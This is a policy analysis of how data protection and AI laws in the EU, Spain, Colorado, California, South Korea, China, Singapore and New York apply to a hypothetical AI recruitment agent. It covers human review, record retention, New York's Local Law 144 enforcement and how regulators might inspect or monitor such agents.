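In guidelines adopted in 2017, the EU's data protection authorities accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need an automated first sift. This employer receives 3,000 a month, and a single recruiter could review every outcome in about 150 hours, so it would struggle to show that full automation is necessary. Consent is doubtful too, because people who need a job may feel unable to refuse. The safest course in Madrid is for a recruiter to decide on each rejection. Approving the system's result with a quick click wouldn't be enough, because the Court of Justice ruled in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives it relies heavily on it.

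The office can find advice specific to agents in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a 71-page guide that Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published in February. The guide treats an agent as a means of processing data, so the employer that chose the agent remains the controller, the GDPR's term for whoever decides why and how to process personal data. To work out each outside company's role, the AEPD suggests asking what its relationship with the employer would be if the employer did the same work without an agent.

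On this approach, the software company that hosts the agent and the model maker that receives the CVs are both processors, which handle data on the employer's behalf. A background-check service that keeps its own files on people is probably a controller in its own right. The roles are different under the AI Act, where the software company is the provider and has most of the duties.

The action inventory is a good start on the record of processing activities, the GDPR's catalogue of what an organisation does with personal data. The employer has to add the purposes, the recipients, any transfers outside the EU, the retention periods and the security measures. AEPD points out that the GDPR sets only a minimum for this record, and recommends making it part of the organisation's quality system. The employer can therefore keep one inventory for both laws.

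The impact assessment needs more separate work. AEPD says using an agent doesn't always require one, but the GDPR requires one for automated evaluations that lead to significant decisions about people, as the recruitment agent's do. The provider's risk file can supply test results and known faults, but it can't show whether this employer needs a background check on every applicant or whether a recruiter has time to read the reports. AEPD stresses that the assessment covers the whole process, including the parts people carry out.

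### Where the Spanish guidance asks for more

AEPD also recommends a minimum security rule, the "Rule of 2", which security researchers adapted from web browsers. Unless a person supervises it, an agent should not combine all three of these:

- processing material that nobody has checked
- access to sensitive information
- automatic actions that change something inside or outside the organisation

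The recruitment agent breaks this rule because it reads CVs from strangers, searches the applicant database and sends emails. It can't do its job without the CVs or the database, so the employer has to have a person review its actions before they take effect. Read strictly, the rule covers invitations and orders for background checks as well as rejections. AEPD calls the rule a starting point from cybersecurity and adds that data protection raises further questions, such as whether the information about an applicant is complete and up to date.

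Some of the guidance is in tension with good practice under the AI Act. Applicants can ask for their data, or in some cases have it erased, and AEPD expects it to be technically possible to carry out such requests in an agent's memory and logs. A provider that saves a copy of the memory every week to trace drift may have to search 52 copies after a year. Notes that identify past hires by a code instead of a name make this easier, but they remain personal data as long as someone can link the code to a person.

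AEPD recommends a "no log" policy for components that serve several purposes, such as the model. The model maker would record where a request came from and what type it was, and the content would go only into the employer's recruitment log. This reduces the number of companies that hold each CV, but if an applicant claims that someone altered the employer's log, nobody can check it against the model maker's.

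That recruitment log should contain more than Article 12 of the AI Act expressly requires. AEPD wants to be able to trace each piece of data from its source to its last use, including who changed it and the purpose and legal basis of each use. In the log for applicant 1187, the entry for the background report would need two more fields, for the purpose and the legal basis.

On human supervision, AEPD asks whether reviewers are free from pressure, have enough time for each decision and can obtain relevant facts that the system left out. It suggests requiring approval before irreversible actions, such as sending communications. It warns organisations against shifting all responsibility to the reviewer when the fault lies in the design.

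An employer that is a bank or an insurer must also consider the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). The law firm Steptoe notes that DORA's rules on resilience and outside suppliers may affect financial companies that deploy agents. DORA requires these companies to keep a register of contracts with technology suppliers, which would include the contract for the agent. They must also send a first report on a major technical incident within 24 hours of learning of it. A single mistaken rejection wouldn't count as a major technical incident, so the employer can't simply reuse its DORA incident procedure for the AI Act.

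### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado adopted a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the governor signed the new law on 14 May 2026, but a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could still delay it from taking effect.

Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that materially influences decisions in seven areas, including employment, housing and insurance. To count as a material influence, an output must affect the result and be more than a trivial factor. Scoring and ranking can be enough, so the law would cover the recruitment agent even if a recruiter made every final decision.

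The developer must tell deployers about intended and harmful uses, known limitations, the categories of training data and how to carry out human review. The provider's instructions under Article 13 of the AI Act contain most of this. The developer must also announce material updates within a reasonable time. A new model version that changes the rankings would probably count as a material update, even if the provider had planned and tested it and so needed no new assessment in the EU.

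In Colorado, deployers have to tell applicants about the technology before using it, and a prominent public notice near the point of contact is enough. After rejecting an applicant, the deployer has 30 days to describe the decision and the technology's role in it. The employer has to send this description to everyone it rejects, whereas under the AI Act applicants have to ask for an explanation. With 3,000 applications and 600 invitations a month, the employer would send 2,400 descriptions, which it could include in its rejection emails. If the agent picked the wrong background report, the applicant could also ask how to correct the mistake.

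Rejected applicants can request a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training and authority, consider the primary evidence and not default to the system's output. That last condition is stricter than the AI Act's requirement that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. However, the commercial limit could let some employers avoid the review.

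Colorado's attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027. The office filed a first draft on 11 August and took comments until at least 26 October, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The law firm Seyfarth reports that the proposal would require companies to suspend a rejection, where possible, while a review is pending.

A revised draft followed on 6 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) objected that companies would see the final rules only shortly before they had to comply. The attorney general had offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw pointed out that this offer doesn't bind later enforcement. An employer can still prepare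 the three-year archive now, because the statute itself sets that period.

### California's privacy and employment rules

California regulates automated decisions through its consumer privacy law, which also protects job applicants. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that the rules apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of roughly $28 million. They cover technology that substantially replaces human decisions, a narrower category than Colorado's. A system falls outside this category if a reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision.

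The recruitment agent sends rejections without a recruiter, so it is covered. From January 2027, the employer must tell applicants how the agent works, what role people play and what rights applicants have, before or when it collects their data. It must normally also offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

The employer does not have to offer these if it uses the technology only to assess whether someone can do the job, and the technology works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. The tests in the AI Act file, such as running 500 applications under two names, would help show that it does. It is less clear that a report about an old dismissal measures someone's ability to do a job.

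The privacy regulations also require a risk assessment. *CCPA Regulations Issue Brief* (2025), by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), explains that a business must complete it before the risky processing begins and hand over the full report if the authorities demand it. According to *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025), an announcement by the state's privacy agency (CPPA), businesses have until 1 April 2028 to submit their first summaries of these assessments and confirm that they carried them out.

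*California Finalizes Pivotal CCPA Regulations on AI Cyber Audits and Risk Governance*, a law firm's note, describes the goal of the risk assessment as restricting or prohibiting processing whose privacy risks outweigh its benefits. The AI Act's risk file doesn't include this comparison, so the employer has to write it, because only the employer knows what it gains from screening applicants with the agent. It must keep the assessment for at least five years, or as long as the processing continues.

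Under California's separate employment regulations, employers must keep records of individual decisions, expressly including data from automated decisions, for at least four years (California Civil Rights Department, *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination*, 2025). An employer that deleted the agent's log after the six months required by the AI Act would therefore break California law. Unlike New York City's law on hiring tools, neither California's nor Colorado's rules require a yearly bias audit.

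The law firm Littler calls the state's privacy rules the most stringent in the country for employers that use such tools. But employers can keep an agent outside the rules on automated decisions by having a person properly review its output.

The employer can use one form to record human reviews everywhere. It would show the reviewer's training and authority, the documents they opened, the time they spent, the result and the reasons. But the same review has different legal effects under different laws. In Madrid it can mean that Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't apply to a rejection, and in Colorado it can answer an applicant's request. It doesn't change the agent's high-risk classification under the AI Act.

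### Frontier models, federal plans and NIST

California's SB 53 applies to the model maker rather than the employer. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest duties, including publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks, apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. All covered developers must publish a report when they release a new model. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The recruitment agent's builder can attach the model report to its technical file, but the report is unlikely to cover mistakes about job applicants.

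Members of Congress have proposed federal rules for the most capable models, but none has become law. Leading AI companies' commitments to the White House are voluntary. Neither the proposals nor the commitments give an employer a defence under state law.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers a voluntary framework that many US companies use to organise their work on AI risk. Its four functions are govern, map, measure and manage. A provider can sort its AI Act records under these headings without much rewriting. For example, the action inventory belongs under "map" and the whole-run tests under "measure". Following the framework can also help a company legally, because a Texas law in force since January 2026 gives companies a defence if they substantially comply with NIST's guidance.

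NIST started work specifically on agents in January 2026, when its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for information on how to secure them. In February, the center launched an initiative on agent standards. Another part of NIST published a concept paper on how agents could identify themselves and prove what they are allowed to do. This work could eventually produce a common format for delegation records, but it doesn't require anyone to keep them.

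### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act lists hiring among the areas where AI can be "high-impact", meaning that it may significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. Operators of such systems need a plan for managing risks, a way to explain results, people to supervise the system and measures to protect users. They must also keep evidence of these measures, and the implementing decree sets the period at five years. The EU AI Act's technical file can supply nearly all of this evidence, though Korean authorities may want it in Korean.

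The act places these duties on companies that develop AI or offer products and services based on it. An employer that uses the agent only for its own hiring is probably a "user" under the act. The software company would then have to give the advance notice to the employer, and the applicants might never see it. South Korea's privacy law fills part of this gap. Since March 2024, it has let people refuse, with some exceptions, a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights or duties, or ask for an explanation.

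China's labelling measures require providers to label AI-generated content visibly where people could mistake it for human work, and to put further information in the file's metadata. A provider can supply content without a visible label if the user asks for it, but must first make the user's responsibilities clear and must keep a log for at least six months. The measures have no separate provisions on agents, but they could require visible labels on an agent's emails. The agent's rankings would fall under the personal information law, which requires an impact assessment for automated decisions.

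A machine-readable mark that meets the EU rules may not satisfy China's, because a mandatory Chinese national standard specifies the labels and metadata. The provider can include both sets of marks in the same email but has to test each separately.

### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's guidance fits agents best, but it is voluntary. The Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026, and AEPD lists it among the references for the Spanish guidance.

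The framework's first step is to limit what an agent can do. Before choosing a task for an agent, an organisation should consider how sensitive the data is, whether the agent can change records or only read them, and whether someone can reverse its actions. It should then give the agent only the tools and data that the task requires, set fixed procedures where the agent shouldn't choose its own steps, and prepare a way to take it offline. On these criteria, reading CVs is a much better first task for the recruitment agent than sending rejections, which the employer could add after several months of good results.

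The framework recommends giving each agent its own identity, linked to a person, a department or a supervising agent, so that its actions can be traced. It also recommends recording what the organisation has authorised the agent to do. An agent acting for a user shouldn't have more permissions than that user. This rule addresses the confused deputy problem more directly than the AI Act does.

Under the framework, responsibility stays with the organisation and the people in it. The framework divides tasks among managers, product teams, security staff and users, and recommends contracts that settle what model makers and tool suppliers must do. It also recommends that people approve actions at defined checkpoints. Its examples of checkpoints closely resemble AEPD's and include high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour. Users should know what the agent can do and whom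 to contact if it fails, and they need training to keep the skills to do the work themselves.

An employer could adopt all of this in Madrid and improve its compliance with the AI Act. But the framework is written for organisations, so it gives a rejected applicant no right to an explanation or an appeal.

### One agent in three cities

Madrid has the longest fixed retention period of the three offices, since the provider must keep the technical file there for ten years. Los Angeles has the longest period for records of individual applicants, at four years. South Korea's five-year rule covers evidence of safety measures and doesn't require keeping a copy of every CV.

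The employer needs separate deletion dates for the two offices. It can't keep everything for the longest period, because the GDPR forbids it to keep personal data for longer than necessary, and a California rule doesn't justify storing applications from Madrid. If each office receives 1,000 applications a month, the Los Angeles archive will hold records on 48,000 applications after four years, while a Madrid archive with a six-month limit would hold 6,000. The agent can use the same log format in both cities, but the employer should restrict each office's access to the other's files.

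Los Angeles also sets the earliest deadline for telling applicants, because the employer must give notice before or when it collects their data. The GDPR requires information at the time of collection, so the employer can meet both deadlines with one notice, which it should put before the first question. A notice above the "submit" button may be too late if the form saves each answer as the applicant types. The employer should also add the details that each city requires. Using the same text in Seoul would tell applicants there about the agent, even if the AI Basic Act requires the software company to inform only the employer.

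One duty in Los Angeles requires a record that none of the other files contains. Under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer must get an applicant's written permission before ordering a background report from an outside service. The employer must also send the applicant a copy of the report and a summary of their rights before rejecting them even partly because of the report. The law sets no exact waiting time between sending these documents and rejecting the applicant, but many employers allow five business days.

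The log shows that the agent read the report and held the rejection for 24 hours, but not that applicant 1187 received a copy or had time to object. For Los Angeles, the provider has to add a step that sends the applicant the report, records its delivery and holds the rejection for several days so that the applicant can object first.

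## Checking whether the duties are enforced and change behaviour

Inspectors in Madrid can also ask for the records that the employer and the provider keep. The AI Act leaves most inspections to national market surveillance authorities, which can't enforce the high-risk duties for recruitment until December 2027, so evidence on whether such duties change what companies do has to come from older rules. New York City has enforced a law on hiring tools since 2023, and researchers and state auditors have examined its results.

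### Who can inspect the agent

National authorities can request documents, evaluate systems and impose fines, as Marcelin explains in *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026). A separate authority may be responsible for financial institutions, so a bank and a supermarket that both used the recruitment agent might have different inspectors.

Article 74 of the Act gives these authorities full access to the provider's documentation and to the data it used to train, validate and test the system. To get the source code, an authority must show that it needs the code to assess compliance and that tests and documents haven't been enough. An inspector with the recruitment agent's code could find the line that treats a missing date of birth as a match. It is less clear whether the power extends to the model, which belongs to another company. Under Article 77, bodies that protect fundamental rights, such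 as equality bodies, can also get the documentation, and can ask for a technical test if the documentation isn't enough to answer their questions.

The EU's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models. Since the July 2026 amendment, it alone also supervises systems built on such a model if the same company or group developed both, according to Cooley. National authorities remain responsible in some sectors, including law enforcement and finance. If the model maker launched its own recruitment agent, the AI Office would supervise it. The national authority would still supervise the software company's agent, built on the same model, but would have to ask the AI Office about the model. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents complicate this division of authority and could delay intervention.

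Article 99 sets the maximum fine for breaching most high-risk duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure applies. A software company with a turnover of €20 million would risk a fine of at most €600,000, and an employer with a turnover of €2 billion would risk up to €60 million. The maximum fine for misleading an authority is €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. Article 99 doesn't list a fine for breaching the duty to explain a decision under Article 86, so any penalty for ignoring applicant 1187's request would depend on national law.

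Enforcement of the rules that already apply began in August 2026, according to the European Parliament. An authority could therefore act today if the agent didn't tell applicants that it is an AI.

### How many authorities exist

Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025. In March 2026, Marcelin found that the Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27 countries. A count by artificialintelligenceact.eu, last updated on 17 June 2026, is slightly more encouraging.

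| Position in June 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Both required types of authority designated | 9 |
| One authority appointed, or plans announced or before parliament | 12 |
| No authority designated | 6 |

The two types of authority are market surveillance authorities and notifying authorities, which approve outside assessors. Recruitment systems don't go to an outside assessor, so only the market surveillance authority matters for them, and some of the 12 countries in the middle row may already have one.

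Neither count covers staff, although Article 70 requires each country to have enough permanent staff who understand AI, data protection and fundamental rights, and to report on its resources every two years. Training or hiring people who can read an AI agent's log takes much longer than designating an existing agency, which a country can do in a day. New York assigned enforcement of its hiring law to an agency without that expertise.

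### What New York's law requires

City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to tools that produce a score, ranking or recommendation and substantially assist or replace a human decision on hiring or promotion. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. Before using such a tool, an employer must:

- have an independent auditor test it for bias, no more than a year earlier
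- publish a summary of the results on its website
- notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days in advance, including which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess

The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the share of a group that the tool selects divided by the same share for the most selected group. In the city's example, an employer selects 48% of male and 47% of female applicants, so the ratio for women is about 0.98. The auditor must also calculate ratios by race and for combinations of race and sex. If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares how often each group scores above the median.

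A US rule of thumb treats a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. A small group's ratio can fall below 0.8 by chance. In the city's example, the employer selects seven of 17 Native American women, giving a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised it to 0.90. The auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and these women are 0.7% of the 2,571 applicants.

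Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although other discrimination laws still apply. The audit doesn't cover age or disability, so the recruitment agent could reject everyone over 50 and still get a perfect result.

The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. *Null Compliance* (2024), the first large study of the law, puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year.

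### How many employers published anything

For that study, 155 students acted as job seekers and searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers, about five months after enforcement began. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, the researchers concluded that job seekers can't be expected to find or use these documents.

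The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not use such a tool, and others may send notices by email or publish the audit where the students didn't find it. Many may have decided that the law doesn't cover them. The city's rules count a tool as substantially assisting a decision only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use the same software, and only the one that gives its score more weight than any other factor would need an audit. The study calls this "null compliance", because outsiders can't tell a breach from an exemption.

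Employers also have a reason to withhold a bad audit, since it could help a rejected applicant sue them. Nearly all published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may produce such even results, or employers with worse results may not have published them.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched again and found 44 reports covering 116 audits by November 2024. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The law therefore created some public information, but these counts don't measure how much discrimination it prevented.

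The law may also have led some employers to give up AI hiring tools. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some did so even without enforcement. Whether that helped applicants depends on how fairly recruiters made decisions without them.

### What the state auditors found

The New York State Comptroller examined the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the main finding was that enforcement was "ineffective".

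The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. These included weaknesses in the data and methods, doubts about auditors' independence and errors in publication, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. All 32 companies had published something, so the findings don't cover employers that had published nothing.

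The auditors also called the city's hotline and pretended to have complaints about hiring tools. Three quarters of the calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post by an IT company, gives the figure as nine of 12 calls and reports that the department received only two complaints in two years.

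A low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance if applicants don't know that a tool assessed them and the hotline sends callers elsewhere. The department had treated the lack of complaints as reassuring. Mayuga (2025), its commissioner at the time, told the city council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that the department had not received a significant number of complaints. She also said that it had no expertise in AI and had received no new resources for the law, and she described its approach as "education-first".

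*Null Compliance* states that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller disagreed, and the text of the law supports the Comptroller, since it doesn't make enforcement depend on a complaint.

### What has changed in New York

The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to track complaints properly, check whether employers renew their audits each year and ask for demonstrations of the tools. It refused to research why there were so few complaints, to set up procedures for finding breaches without a complaint, or to investigate all the potential violations the auditors had found.

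The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, and that it is examining algorithmic decisions. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. In October 2026, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* described a city strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws. The department is better equipped than it was during the audit, but these changes don't yet show that more employers comply.

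### Which of these problems recur in the AI Act

| Problem in New York | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Employers decide whether the law covers them | Providers decide whether their system is high-risk |
| Nobody can tell a breach from an exemption | Providers that claim an exception must register; those that think their system isn't on the list at all need not |
| The city waited for complaints | Authorities can act on their own initiative, if they have the staff |
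| Duties fall only on employers | Most duties fall on the provider |

The registration duty is an important difference. Cooley notes that the Commission proposed to abolish it for providers that claim an exception, but Parliament and the Council refused, so an inspector can still search the database for hiring tools whose providers consider them harmless. The database is less useful for finding an office assistant that its maker never classified as a recruitment tool, or for identifying which private employers use a registered agent.

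In principle, complaints should also work better in the EU, but the authority can't rely on them to find cases of mistaken identity. Employers must tell applicants that they are using a high-risk system, and Article 85 lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach complain to the authority. However, applicants can only suspect mistaken identity if they learn about the background report.

The EU's main advantage is that it regulates the provider. If an authority finds a faulty identity check in the recruitment agent, the provider can correct it for every customer. New York would have to pursue the employers one by one, although most of them rent their tools and can't change the software.

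### Inspecting the recruitment agent

Suppose an authority inspects the agent in June 2028. It could use the following procedure, which the Act doesn't prescribe.

| Step | What the inspector does | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Pick ten rejected applicants | Draws them at random from the mailbox's own list of sent emails | A rejection has no matching run in the log |
| Rebuild each run | Follows the application from the CV to the email, using only the log | An event is missing, or nothing connects the report to the score |
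| Compare with the technical file | Checks the model, prompt, tools, permissions and safeguards | The log shows something the file doesn't cover, or a safeguard that didn't work |
| Test the stop function | Asks the recruiter on duty to stop the agent while an invented applicant's rejection is on hold and a background check is open | The email leaves, the order stays open, part of the log disappears, or the recruiter needs help |
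| Interview the overseer | Speaks to the recruiter without a manager present and compares the answers with the log | The recruiter doesn't know the agent's main faults, needs permission to cancel a rejection, or has no time to open the files |

The mailbox's list also includes any rejections missing from the agent's log. Ten runs contain about 200 events, which take ten hours to read at three minutes each.

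If applicant 1187 is among the ten, comparing the case with the file requires some judgement. The provider could argue that its safeguard covers only details that "differ", and that a missing date of birth does not differ. The inspector should still record a failure, because the report was used in the score without a confirmed identity. An outdated prompt number in the file is less serious if the provider can show that it tested the new prompt.

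In the interview, the inspector could usefully ask the recruiter to show the last rejection they cancelled. If the recruiter hasn't cancelled any of the roughly 7,200 rejections since March, something is probably wrong, because the provider's own test suggests that about 21 of them were mistaken. The inspector could then test the recruiter with a few invented applications, as the employer can do each month.

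Ten cases are enough to test the records but not to estimate how often the agent makes mistakes. If seven of 2,400 monthly rejections are wrong, ten random cases have only about a 3% chance of including one. The inspector would need about 1,000 cases for a 95% chance. Searching the whole log for a known fault, such as the missing dates of birth, is much quicker.

### Whether inspectors can keep up

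Even a thorough inspection covers very little of an agent's work. Ten cases are about 0.03% of the 36,000 applications the agent handles in a year, and what it stores in memory may have changed how it ranks applicants by the time the authority returns. If each inspection takes one person two weeks, an inspector can do about 20 a year and would need 25 years to visit 500 employers. Inspecting providers first would help with faults in the software but not with recruiters who approve everything without reading it.

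Gardhouse and colleagues argue that intermittent oversight doesn't give regulators the tools to supervise agents or intervene in their actions. They also doubt that governments can easily supply the expertise and money needed. The case for continuous supervision is that software can check every run, while a person can read only a few. The Act already lets authorities access documentation and data remotely where appropriate, but only as far as their tasks require. A permanent feed of live logs would therefore probably need a clearer legal basis.

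Continuous supervision could take several forms, and the objections don't apply equally to all of them.

| What the authority receives | What it could detect | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly totals by group of applicants | Gradual discrimination | Companies may improve the figure without improving the decisions |
| A daily hash of the log | Later changes to the log | It doesn't show whether the entries were true |
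| Results of invented applications sent at random times | Faults in the working agent | Invented applicants could take real interview slots |
| Every event as it happens | Individual errors, perhaps before a rejection leaves | Cost, secrecy and privacy |

The cost of monitoring depends more on the staff who respond to alarms than on storage. If an authority monitored 20 groups of applicants at each of 500 employers, it would check 10,000 invitation rates a month. With an alarm threshold of three standard errors, it would get about 27 false alarms a month even if no agent had changed. Staff would have to investigate each one, because an authority that ignores its alarms learns nothing from them.

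Companies also have reasons to keep some information secret. A live feed would reveal prompts, cut-off scores and hiring plans, and applicants could learn from a leak which phrases the agent rewards. The Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets, but a central store of many companies' logs would still attract hackers.

Privacy is the strongest objection to sending every event. The state would build up a file on people just because they applied for a job. Sending totals and hashes instead avoids most of this problem. Totals for small groups still need care, because if only one applicant has a rare characteristic, the total for that group is information about that person.

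For recruitment, an authority would probably do best to collect monthly totals and daily hashes from every provider, submit a few invented applications, and inspect wherever the figures look wrong. It would gain little by watching in real time, because the employer already holds rejections for 24 hours and its own program can check each one before it is sent. The case against real-time monitoring is weaker for an agent that makes instant payments, because a monthly total would arrive long after the money had gone.

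None of these data feeds would solve New York's first problem, because an employer that believes, or wants to believe, that the law doesn't cover its agent would send no data. To find such employers, an authority could ask the makers of office assistants which customers have connected the assistants to an applicant database.
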